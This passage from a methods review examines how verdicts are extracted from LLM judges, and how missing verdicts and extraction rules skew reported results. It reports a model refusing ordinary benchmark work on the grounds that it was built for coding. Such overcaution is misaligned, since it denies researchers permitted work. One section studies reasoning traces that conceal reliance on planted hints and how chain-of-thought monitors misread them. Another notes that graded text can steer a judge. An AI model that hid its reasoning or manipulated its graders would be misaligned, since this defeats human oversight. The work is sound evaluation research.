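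An explicit "cannot tell" is different, because the judge has reached a conclusion. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) treats "not enough information" as a verdict on a claim and never counts a badly formatted reply as one. But its program also records "not enough information" when a verdict fails certain checks, for example when the judge calls a claim supported but rates no passage as clearly supporting it. The final count of "not enough information" therefore includes both the judge's own verdicts and the program's corrections.

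| What happened | How to recognise it | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The provider flags it, or the judge declines in ordinary prose | A different judge |
| Output cut off before the verdict | The provider reports that the output reached its limit | A higher limit |
| Malformed answer | The output is complete, but the parser finds no single label | A more tolerant parser or a schema |
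| Explicit "cannot tell" | The judge writes it | A category of its own, and perhaps a human reviewer |

The same output can appear to fit two of these categories. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a Gemini judge got stuck in a loop and produced malformed text until it hit the token limit. Its unreadable rate of about 24% disappeared when a schema was used.

### A refusal is not a disagreement

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 judges give the same verdict when the instruction is worded differently. They sorted every call into three outcomes. A *verdict* is a response that the parser can map to an allowed label. A *refusal* is a response that the provider flags as declined, usually with no text. A *malformed output* is a completed response that the parser can't map to an allowed label.

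The agreement score excludes refusals. A judge that answers one wording and refuses the other has given only one verdict, so it would be wrong to count the pair as a disagreement. Treating "refused" as a third label would be worse, because a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Counting refusals separately from malformed outputs also helps show why verdicts are missing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to pick the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19, its 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed outputs. Counting the refusals as malformed would put the rate of formatting errors at 41.7%. Among the 751 calls it didn't refuse, the rate was 22.4%, which is still high. No parser could have recovered verdicts from the refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 5.1% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

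Bellibatlu and colleagues' decision to count malformed outputs as disagreements is harder to defend. They reason that the judge did complete an answer, but a verdict that couldn't be read may well have matched the other one in its pair. Sonnet's outputs were malformed 32.7% of the time in one half of the wording pairs and 12.2% in the other, so much of its apparent inconsistency could be a formatting problem. The researchers recognise this and don't treat the result as evidence about wording.

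The scheme also has no category for "cannot tell". Several judges answered "UNCLEAR" when the prompt allowed only fixed labels, and these answers were classed as malformed although they were readable. A refusal written in ordinary prose, without a flag from the provider, would also be classed as malformed.

### What each treatment assumes

Dropping the case, as AISI's Inspect does with unreadable verdicts, assumes that the missing verdicts would have split the same way as the rest. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) drops unreadable scores but checks this assumption. Failures stayed below 3% for every judge, and the mix of causes was similar whether or not the researchers had altered the input to provoke bias. The low rate is more reassuring than the similar mix, because dropping 3% of verdicts can't move a pass rate by more than three points.

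A bigger sample doesn't fully make up for larger losses, because the extra items restore the sample size but don't replace the kind of item on which the judge fails. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash on 300 items, compared with 200 for most of the other judges, because parsing failures left only 245 usable.

Dropping explicit "cannot tell" verdicts is reasonable if someone reads the cases first. Aamir and Bin Adil read all 11 "retracted" and "unclear" verdicts in their pilot, and later a sample from the full study. They then excluded both categories when counting how often a model changed its answer.

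Counting a missing verdict as the judge's error makes sense when the judge itself is being tested, because an unreadable verdict is useless to the judge's users. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) and *PRIMEAPE* both do this. But this method doesn't help estimate how many answers the judge would have passed.

Counting a missing or unreadable verdict as a failure of the tested model assumes the worst about that model. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent the same risky prompts to four models many times, had GPT-4o mini label the responses, and counted any response without a readable label as a safety failure. This is defensible as a pessimistic estimate for one model, but it can distort a comparison between models, because the judge may fail to give a readable label more often for one model's style or subject matter.

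In Broadwater's data the choice made no difference, because all 72,620 judge outputs received a label. But some of those labels may not reflect actual verdicts. When parsing failed, the program searched the text for any of the label names, so a refusal to discuss "harmful" content could have been labeled "harmful".

Penalizing malformed text is fairer when the tested model wrote it, but the penalty can still mislead. One task in *EHR-Bench* (2026), a recruitment benchmark, gives a verdict score of zero to any answer the JSON parser can't read. MiniMax-M3 produced readable JSON in only 298 of 872 replies, so its verdict score could not exceed 34%. A simple text search found exactly one verdict in every reply, and 70% of those verdicts were right. Someone choosing a model to assess job candidates would want to know both figures.

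Retrying assumes that the failure was unrelated to the verdict, which is usually true of network errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* retries those up to a limit of three attempts, but it never reruns an invalid answer to get a better one. Rerunning invalid answers can bias the labels. Suppose a judge is equally likely to choose pass or fail, and all its passes are readable but only half its fails are. Rerunning until an answer parses gives a pass with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. Dropping the unreadable outputs would introduce the same bias, but after retries it is harder to notice because the table has no gaps.

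Guessing, as Grok 4.3 did with the 86 empty outputs, has the same drawback. It relies on the wrong guesses roughly cancelling out, which nobody can check unless the guesses are marked as such.

### How far the pass rate could move

Suppose a judge writes 1,000 outputs, of which 240 are unreadable and 608 of the other 760 are passes. Dropping the unreadable outputs gives a pass rate of 608 / 760 = 80%. The rate over all 1,000 outputs would be 608 / 1,000 = 60.8% if the unreadable ones were really all fails, and 848 / 1,000 = 84.8% if they were all passes.

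In general, if a share m of the verdicts is missing and a share p of the readable ones are passes, the full pass rate lies between

(1 − m) × p and (1 − m) × p + m

This range is always m wide, here 24 points. The reported 80% is much closer to the top because most readable verdicts are passes, so the missing verdicts could lower the pass rate far more than they could raise it.

| Treatment of the 240 outputs | Pass rate |
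|---|---|
| Count them as fails | 60.8% |
| Guess by tossing a coin | about 72.8% |
| Drop them | 80.0% |
| Count them as passes | 84.8% |

Suppose a second model gets 752 passes from 990 readable verdicts, with 10 missing. Its reported rate is 76.0% and its range is 75.2% to 76.2%. The first model's reported rate is four points higher, but its range extends far below and above the second model's, so we can't tell from these data which model is better.

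The range assumes nothing about the missing verdicts, so it can be discouragingly wide. Bellibatlu and colleagues report a range of 0.486 to 0.746 for Sonnet's agreement with itself on the COVID-19 passages. The best way to narrow the range is to recover some of the verdicts. If a more tolerant parser recovers 200 of the 240 missing verdicts in the example, and 120 of those are passes, the range shrinks to between 72.8% and 76.8%, which shows that the original 80% was too high.

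(These ranges cover only the missing verdicts. Sampling error and the judge's own mistakes come on top.)

### Missing verdicts are not random

Judges tend to fail on particular items, prompts and settings, so the readable verdicts are rarely a fair sample. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that GPT-5.2 gave no verdict line in 19.3% of its samples with an output limit of 1,024 tokens, in 0.6% with 4,096, and in none with 32,768. The prompt asked for the verdict on the first line, so in the samples without a verdict the model had probably used up the limit on hidden reasoning before it began to answer.

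A judge that runs out of tokens has usually been reasoning for a long time, which presumably happens more often on hard items. Dropping the unfinished outputs would then leave an easier set. The experiment is too small to show whether this changed the score. On the 90 pairs of functions tested at both limits, GPT-5.2 got six pairs right at 1,024 tokens and eight at 32,768, a difference that could easily be chance.

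The same token limit also affects models very differently. DeepSeek-R1 still lacked a verdict line in 11.0% of samples at 4,096 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash hit the limit in 10% of samples even at 32,768. A study that gave every judge 4,096 tokens would lose almost no verdicts from GPT-5.2 but about a ninth of those from DeepSeek-R1.

The same model can give unreadable answers more often when the questions are harder. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern searches failed to parse 0.1% of Llama 3 8B's answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 25.2% of its answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. These are test answers, but judges' verdicts pose the same parsing problem.

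The wording of the criteria can have an even larger effect. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, 23 of 306 replies were invalid under strict criteria and 188 of 306 under neutral ones. A comparison that dropped the invalid replies would rest on 283 verdicts under the strict criteria and 118 under the neutral ones.

*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models can tell universal social norms from those of a particular culture. Seventeen models gave no unreadable answers, while three others (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) gave 74 between them. Rereading those answers with looser patterns recovered none, and neither did sending each prompt a second time. These models answered thousands of other prompts readably, so random failures should mostly have cleared up on the second attempt. The particular items therefore seem to cause the problem,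 although a model running with little randomness might have repeated its first answer.

The remaining model, Claude Haiku 4.5, often refused the task on the grounds that it was designed for software development. The researchers did not ask it again. Even with the looser patterns, 486 of its 3,323 multiple-choice answers were unreadable.

Liang and colleagues keep unreadable answers in the total but don't count them as errors. In the classification task, they calculate accuracy as 100% minus the error rate, so an unreadable answer counts as correct. This adds 1.7 points to Haiku's accuracy.

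In another task, GPT-5.5 judged whether the models' responses to false statements about cultural norms were appropriate, evasive or harmful. The first parser missed 1,166 of the judge's verdicts on Haiku because each was the single word "Evasive", and the parser was written to find that word inside a longer answer. Dropping these verdicts would have removed nearly all the evasive responses from Haiku's results. A corrected parser recovered the verdicts from the stored text without calling the judge again.

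Even when every response has a label, evasive responses can make a model look safer by lowering its overall rate of harmful responses. Haiku had the lowest rate, at 25.4%, but 19.8% of its responses were evasive, compared with at most 0.9% for any other model. Among the responses in which Haiku took a position, 31.7% were harmful, worse than o3-mini's 29.0%. The researchers sensibly leave Haiku out when they name the safest model.

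### What to report

Researchers should publish counts of unreadable outputs by type, because the remedy depends on the type. If the 240 in the example consist of 150 refusals, 60 cut-off outputs and 30 malformed ones, a higher token limit and a better parser could recover up to 90 of them, narrowing the range to 15 points. If all 240 are refusals, only another judge or a human will help. The counts should be given for each tested model and each judge, and for each prompt if the study compares prompts. Where refusals cluster on a few items, as in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, counts per item are also worth giving.

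The report should describe how missing verdicts were handled, including the number of retries and any fallback that fills in a guess, and give the lowest and highest possible rates beside the main rate. This range adds almost nothing when 1% of verdicts are missing, but it may be the most important figure in the table when 24% are missing.

Comparisons between judges also need results on the items that every judge answered. Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated the scores of the three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 COVID-19 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The scores moved by at most 0.008, so the differences between the judges did not arise because they had answered different items. The same check works when one judge grades several models, using the items on which every model received a readable verdict. Using only shared items makes a comparison fairer, but these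 are often the easier or less sensitive items, so their pass rate is a poor estimate for the full set.

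## How far results depend on the extraction rule

Even when every output gets a label, the total can depend heavily on the extraction rule. Changing the rule had a tiny median effect in the vulnerability tests, where most outputs had a verdict line, and a large one in Verma's maths tests, where the outputs contained many numbers that a rule could extract. Rules can differ even more on text with no verdict.

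### One set of traces, three classifiers

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers over the same 10,276 reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards its answer). Twelve open models had answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as B. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. Others claimed that the model had chosen B in an earlier conversation, that the automated grader expected B, or that B came from unauthorised access to the answer key. A fifth put B in a fake answer key in the question's metadata.

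Young kept only the cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer, and asked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. A trace that does so counts as *faithful*, because it reveals what influenced the answer. The three classifiers were:

- A pattern search, with about three dozen patterns such as "stanford professor" or "answer key database". A match means yes, and no match means no.
- A pipeline, which accepts every match from the pattern search and sends the remaining traces to a panel of three language models, where the majority decides.
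- Claude Sonnet 4, which read every trace and answered yes or no.

The panel and Sonnet used the same prompt, which appears in the companion paper, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Both had to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the model used it as a reason for its answer. If the model mentions the hint only to dismiss it or check it independently, the label should be no.

The pattern search classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The panel can only add to the pattern search's matches, so the pipeline's rate could not be lower. It is unclear whether the panel added about eight points or less than one, because Young's results for the pattern search average 74.4% by model but 81.9% by type of hint.

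| Model | Pattern search | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% (5th) | 84.9% (2nd) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 80.2% (7th) | 56.9% (10th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

The pipeline's rate averaged 12 points above Sonnet's across the 12 models, but the gap ranged from −9 to +31 points, with a standard deviation of 11. The models' ranking changes because the gap is not the same for every model.

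Most of the reordering comes from two models, Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The rank correlation between the pipeline and Sonnet is 0.67 for all 12 models and 0.93 without those two. Qwen falls mostly because of the professor hint. Sonnet judged only 24% of Qwen's traces faithful for that hint, the lowest figure for any model, but 96% for the grader hint. Qwen's overall rate therefore depends on how many of its traces came from each hint. If the five hints were weighted equally, Sonnet's labels would rank Qwen third instead of seventh.

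### Why kappa and alpha disagree

The professor hint, which Young calls the sycophancy hint, produced the largest disagreement:

| | Sonnet: yes | Sonnet: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: yes | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline: no | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The two classifiers agree on 1,149 of the 2,034 traces (56.5%). Young reports a kappa of 0.06. Krippendorff's alpha for the same table is about −0.18, calculated with the formulas in the section on content analysis.

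The pipeline says yes to 97.2% of traces and Sonnet to 53.9%, so the chance agreement in kappa is 53.7%, just below the observed figure. Alpha pools all 4,068 labels, of which 75.6% are yeses. Two random labels from that pool would match 63.1% of the time, so 56.5% is worse than chance:

α = 1 − 0.435 / 0.369 = −0.18

The two scores differ by 0.24 here, compared with about 0.01 in the earlier parser example, where the errors were also one-sided. The gap is this large because there are so many disagreements and nearly all of them run in one direction. Alpha treats the classifiers as interchangeable coders that should return yes about equally often, so a difference in their yes rates lowers alpha.

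The two sets of labels are more closely related than a kappa of 0.06 would suggest. Given how often each classifier said yes, they could have agreed on at most 1,153 traces, and they agreed on 1,149. The pipeline accepted all but two of the traces that Sonnet accepted. If the labels were unrelated, there would have been about 30 such exceptions.

| Hint | Traces | Only pipeline says yes | Only Sonnet says yes | Kappa | Alpha |
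|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 883 | 2 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Model's own earlier answer | 650 | 267 | 52 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 151 | 297 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grader's expectation | 2,829 | 313 | 230 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 432 | 141 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

For the grader hint, the disagreements are more evenly split, and kappa and alpha coincide. The pipeline's rate and Sonnet's differ by only 2.9 points, but the two classifiers labelled 19% of the individual traces differently. Young concludes that the choice of classifier barely matters for this hint, which is true of the rate, but the choice would matter a great deal to anyone using the labels to pick out traces for review.

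### Mention or reliance?

Young gives an example of a typical disagreement. A model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The pattern search records a yes because it matches the mention of the professor, while Sonnet records a no because the trace presents the answer as the result of the model's own analysis.

Both labels are correct under their own definitions. The pattern search checks whether the trace *mentions* the hint, and Sonnet checks whether the trace shows the model *relying* on it. A trace that openly relies on the hint will nearly always mention it, so nearly every trace Sonnet labels yes also gets a yes from the pipeline. The pipeline mixes the two definitions, because a mention is enough when a pattern matches, but the panel requires reliance for everything else.

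This is a fault in the codebook and not random error, so another 10,000 traces would only measure the same gap more precisely.

The two definitions can't explain every disagreement. Across all five hints, the pipeline and Sonnet gave different verdicts on 2,768 traces. In 722 of them, Sonnet returned a yes, while the pattern search found nothing and the panel, using the same prompt as Sonnet, returned a no. Young suggests that Sonnet picked up indirect references to the metadata, such as a remark about the "expected format". The panel could have picked those up too, but it may have missed them because it was given at most 4,000 characters of each trace, while Sonnet was given up to 8,000, including the end. The models may also interpret text differently.

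In the other 2,046 disagreements, only the pipeline produced a yes label. At most about 840 of those labels came from the panel, so at least 1,200 came from pattern matches. The classifiers were therefore applying different definitions in between 44% and 74% of all their disagreements.

A better codebook would specify in advance how to label the professor example. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote such a rule into the answer options of their judge's prompt. The judge answers A if the model mentions the planted cue and uses it as a significant part of its reasoning. It answers B if the model reaches its conclusion independently and mentions the cue only afterwards, or never mentions it.

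That makes the label clear, but B still combines two different kinds of trace. Separate fields for "mentions the hint" and "presents the hint as a reason" would distinguish them. In Young's data, the traces where the model mentions the hint but claims it reached its answer independently may be the most interesting, because the model had switched to the hinted answer. A reader of such a trace would know that a hint existed but would probably be misled about its effect.

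### Is faithfulness a property of the model?

The data support the conclusion that the measured rate of faithfulness depends on how faithfulness is defined. Young draws a stronger conclusion, that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. But a country's unemployment rate also depends on whether it includes people who have given up looking for work, and each version is still a fact about the country. Statisticians publish several versions under different names.

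The stronger claim requires evidence that careful coders still disagree when they apply one clear definition to the same full traces. Young's study had no human labels. Its significance tests show that the classifiers' rates differ by more than chance, but one badly biased classifier would produce the same result. The best evidence for the stronger claim is the 722 traces on which the panel and Sonnet differed, but the two saw different amounts of text.

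Young also compares DeepSeek-R1's results (94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet) with the 39% in an earlier Anthropic study. The classifier is only one of several differences between the studies. *Lie to Me* also used more explicit hints and possibly a later version of the model.

Young sensibly advises publishing the exact classifier prompts and running at least two classifiers. Young also advises reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, but a range is less helpful when its ends measure different things. Publishing a mention rate and a reliance rate, each with its own error estimate, would be clearer.

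### From traces to a monitor's rationale

These classifiers label the trace directly. Sonnet acted as a monitor that answers in one word, so its answers needed almost no extraction. When a monitor writes a rationale, the extraction rule has to recover what the monitor concluded about the trace, which is usually easier than labeling the trace itself. The 13-point gap between the pipeline and Sonnet is therefore a poor estimate of how much extraction rules would differ on a monitor's rationales, particularly if the monitor ends with a verdict line.

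An extraction rule can still confuse mention with reliance. A search for "professor" would flag both of these invented rationales, although only the second describes reliance: "The model cites the professor but derives the answer itself" and "The model defers to the professor". Monitors often name the behaviour they are looking for to rule it out, so a keyword search will probably overcount.

Yang and colleagues describe a case in which labels for the trace and the rationale should differ. A hint in the metadata gave the answer as C. The model wrote that the metadata might be wrong and kept its own answer, B, but the monitor claimed that the model had relied on the hint anyway. The trace label should record that the model mentioned the hint and resisted it, while the rationale label should record that the monitor claimed reliance.

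An extraction rule cannot fix a vague question in the monitor's prompt. If the prompt asks only whether the model "acknowledged" the hint, one monitor may count any mention of the hint while another counts only reliance on it, and their rationales may not show which definition they used. The definition has to be in the monitor's prompt as well as in the codebook for its outputs.

### Splitting the variation

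Once the definition is fixed, researchers can measure how much of the remaining variation comes from the extraction rule. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, does this by varying each possible source of error in one experiment and estimating the variance that each contributes. For written verdicts, the sources are the item, the judge, the repeated run and the extraction rule. One workable layout is:

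| Who | Reads | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Judges A, B and C | Each of 200 items, three times | 1,800 stored outputs |
| Pattern search | Every stored output, once | 1,800 labels |
| Reader model | Every stored output, twice | 3,600 labels |
| Two human coders | The same random 200 outputs, without the items | 400 labels |

Only the judges' 1,800 outputs need new judgements. Every rule then labels the same stored text, so a difference between rules can't come from a judge giving a different verdict when run again. When the rules give different labels, the human labels show which is right.

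The reader model runs twice because its randomness couldn't be isolated from a single run. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) describes a similar experiment in automated essay scoring, with 300 people, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. That experiment has only one score for each combination, so the four-way interaction can't be separated from random error.

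With n_I items, n_J judges, n_R runs and n_E rules, the variance of the overall pass rate is

σ²_J/n_J + σ²_E/n_E + σ²_JE/(n_J n_E) + σ²_I/n_I + σ²_IJ/(n_I n_J) + σ²_IE/(n_I n_E) + σ²_IJE/(n_I n_J n_E) + σ²_R/(n_I n_J n_R) + σ²_error/(n_I n_J n_R n_E)

σ²_J measures how much judges differ in overall leniency, σ²_E does the same for rules, and σ²_JE is large when a rule misreads one particular judge. None of these three shrinks as the number of items grows. The remaining terms all do.

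This invented example uses a single run. The standard deviation is 3 percentage points across judges, 2 across rules, and 2 for mismatches between judges and rules. σ²_I is 0.10, σ²_IJ is 0.04, σ²_R is 0.02, and the remaining rule-related terms total 0.02.

| Design | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 500 items, one judge, one unchecked rule | 4.5 points |
| 5,000 items, one judge, one unchecked rule | 4.2 points |
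| 500 items, one judge, a rule that reads every verdict correctly | 3.5 points |
| 500 items, three judges, a rule that reads every verdict correctly | 2.3 points |

Ten times as many items help less here than fixing the rule.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out the same limit for comparisons between models. What matters then is whether a judge favours particular models, since a judge that is equally harsh on all of them leaves the ranking alone. Let σ²_s be the real variance between models and σ²_sj the variance from such favouritism. With one judge and unlimited items, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences is

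σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

On questions from MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, this ceiling was 0.80 for six current judges and 0.60 when Anand added three others, one of them deliberately weak. It rose to 0.99 when judges compared two answers instead of scoring each alone. The same algebra applies to an extraction rule that makes more errors with verdicts on some models than on others.

How much the other sources of variation matter depends on the question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed three judges' safety ratings of 141 model responses. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and repeated runs for less than 0.5%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, rerunning a judge changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of its verdicts, depending on the judge and benchmark, but the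 main judge's top five models stayed the same in all ten runs. For most purposes, adding a second judge is a better use of money than adding a third run. Neither study estimates the effect of the extraction rule separately, so its typical share of the variation remains unknown.

A run component near zero can also be an artefact. In Anand's experiment, 99.8% of repeat calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which made every judge look perfectly consistent. Comparing response identifiers revealed the copies.

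With only two rules, the estimate of σ²_E is very rough, so researchers should also publish each rule's pass rate. A judge's written verdict usually has one correct reading, so averaging a good parser with a broken one makes the result less accurate, even though it reduces the variance on paper. A large rule component is a reason to read the outputs on which the rules disagree.

Messing treats different versions of a prompt as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing, and the same condition should apply to extraction rules. By that standard, Young's pattern search and Sonnet belong in separate analyses. Ignoring the condition can inflate the apparent effect of the prompt. In one of Messing's tests, on a multiple-choice benchmark, four versions of the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth version did not ask for a letter, and many of the answers ran on until they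 were cut off. If Messing had kept that version and scored those answers as wrong, the prompt's share would have risen to 70%, but much of that would have come from missing answers rather than a change in what the models knew.

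## How the extraction step can be manipulated

The same choices that make results vary by accident also let people manipulate them. An analyst can try several prompts, models and rules and report whichever gives the most welcome result. Whoever wrote the graded text can influence what the judge writes, and therefore what the rule finds, without making the text better. If developers train a model on the labels, it will drift towards whatever gets a good label, even if nobody intends this and quality doesn't improve.

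### Choosing a setup after seeing the results

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much room an analyst has. They use the term *LLM hacking* for any case in which the configuration of a language model leads a researcher to a false conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. The configuration includes the model, the prompt, the settings and the way outputs become labels. If Φ is the set of reasonable configurations, then for a given hypothesis

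risk = the probability that a configuration drawn at random from Φ gives a false conclusion

feasibility = 1 if at least one configuration in Φ gives the false conclusion that someone wants, and 0 otherwise

Risk is what an honest researcher faces, while feasibility applies to one who tries everything and reports the best result.

The experiment covered 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test on human labels and on the models' labels, and compared the conclusions.

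| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The false positive rate is a share of the hypotheses with no real difference, and the other two error rates are shares of the hypotheses with a real difference. The overall risk gives the two groups equal weight, so it is half the sum of the three rates.

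Someone who searched for a configuration that gave the result they wanted could do far more damage. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one configuration produced a false effect. A search could also hide 98.1% of the real effects and reverse 68.3% of them. With only the seven strongest models, the rate of false effects falls to 69.7% and the rate of hidden effects to 68.1%. These estimates are fairer because a reviewer would probably object to a study that relied on a model with one billion parameters. Seven models with at least five prompts each still allow 35 or more attempts. If each attempt had independently had about a 27% chance of a false positive, almost every hypothesis with no real difference would have produced at least one. About 30% produced none, so the errors cluster on particular hypotheses.

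Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where the false-positive risk approached 70%. High agreement between human annotators did not predict a lower risk. Writing a more detailed prompt or adding examples also made little difference.

The study is limited as evidence about extraction because it used one kind of pattern search throughout, so its figures measure the effect of models and prompts, not of the extraction method. The models it tested are also old. It treats a human result just short of significance as "no difference", so some of the false positives may be real effects.

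Analysts have less room to manipulate results with newer judges, at least when the judges are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark 600 answers to very hard questions, using 60 combinations of model, prompt detail and reasoning effort. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but this figure is inflated because the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts were treated as the truth for most items. Changing the model shifted the share of errors that were too lenient by up to 56.1 percentage points. Because only 3.5% of verdicts were wrong, even that shift would change the pass rate by only about four percentage points (2 × 0.035 × 0.561).

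There can be much more room for manipulation when there is no reference answer. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, two judges assessed the same 9,874 checklist items and agreed on 92.8% of them, but one passed 82.1% of the items and the other 88.0%. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, so picking the more lenient judge would help someone advertising a high pass rate more than someone claiming first place.

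*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) shows how a prompt can change a study's main finding. Three small models labelled 280 tweets as against abortion, in favour of it or neither. The reference labels classed 67.5% as against. Mistral 7B labelled 37.1% as against when the prompt stressed safety and fairness, and 53.9% when it asked for brief reasoning first. One researcher could therefore report that a minority of the tweets opposed abortion and another that a majority did, each using a defensible prompt. Part of the gap may come from extraction, because the reasoning prompt produced longer outputs and the parser had to find the label in the last line.

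An analyst can manipulate the result without a second prompt by running the same one several times and choosing which run to report. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran an unchanged GPT-4.1 judge three times on the same answers from two models. The total moved by only about one point, but one of the models ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. An analyst could easily report only the second run, and readers of the paper couldn't tell.

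### Fixing the choices in advance

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they have results, is the standard defence. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, preregistered a comparison of judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They froze the prompt, the parser, the rule for combining verdicts and the analysis code before requesting any of the verdicts they would report. After seeing results from three judges, they dropped another and changed how a majority vote treats ties and missing verdicts. They disclosed both changes, so readers can check what each one affects and see, for example, that none of the registered hypotheses uses the vote.

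However, preregistration is weaker here than in a clinical trial. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that anyone can run a released model in private, find a configuration that gives the desired result, and then register it. Extraction rules are even easier to manipulate this way, because a program can run hundreds of them over stored outputs in minutes. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register the whole procedure, including the parsing and exclusion rules, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

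They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day should have been judged lower in calories half the time. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it led to the second day being judged lower at least 53% of the time. Of 44 such hacks, 32 (72.7%) failed on the next model. In the other task, detecting AI-written peer reviews, 17 of 23 failed.

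Those rates are less impressive than they look. Each figure rests on about 100 diary pairs, so chance could easily produce a three-point shift. Only 44 of the 184 usable diary results crossed the threshold, so a result picked at random had a 76% chance of not crossing it. Success on one model therefore hardly predicted success on the next, as the protocol requires, but many of the "hacks" were probably luck. A prompt that really pushes models towards one answer may transfer to other models more often.

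A frozen extraction rule keeps any bugs it has. Aamir and Bin Adil's search recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. Researchers should correct a bug like this even if the rule was in the plan, report when and why they changed the rule, and publish the results under both versions.

Reporting results under several extraction rules makes a convenient choice easier to spot, and it takes almost no extra work when the outputs are stored. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible setups in advance and repeating each one unchanged. Thomas and colleagues object that the analyst still chooses which alternatives to include. The alternatives can also share an error. Kotte's three models and four prompts gave 12 estimates of opposition to abortion, from 25.0% to 53.9%, all well below the reference figure of 67.5%.

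AI agents that analyse data need the same discipline. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that explicit or repeated encouragement could substantially steer the agents' conclusions, and that filtering by an auditor reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

### When the judge quotes the text it grades

Judges often quote the answer they are assessing, so the text that the extraction rule searches includes words written by the answer's author. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, requires its judge to cite a fragment of the answer whenever it finds a breach of a prohibition. Of 1,343 such fragments, 93.7% appear in the graded answer, allowing for lost formatting and partial quotation.

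A rule that searches the whole output doesn't distinguish the judge's own words from those it repeats from the text being judged. In the earlier example, where a judge repeats a student's claim before rejecting it, the last-mention fallback in *SLMJury* would record a pass, even if the student hadn't tried to manipulate the label. None of these studies measured how often quotation changes a label.

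Removing quotations before the search would help only partly, because judges drop formatting and shorten or reorder the passages they quote. In *TenetBench*, an exact search found 62.3% of the fragments, so a filter based on exact matches would leave about a third of the genuine quotations in place.

A parser is safer if it reads only a field that the judge fills in separately from any quoted material. The judges in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which matches patients to clinical trials, return structured output, and only the verdict field counts as a vote. The parser in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) could fall back on free text, but according to the study's records, all 9,060 verdicts came from the field. The study kept only digital fingerprints of the raw outputs, which can't be turned back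 into text, so later readers can't check whether the parser read the outputs correctly.

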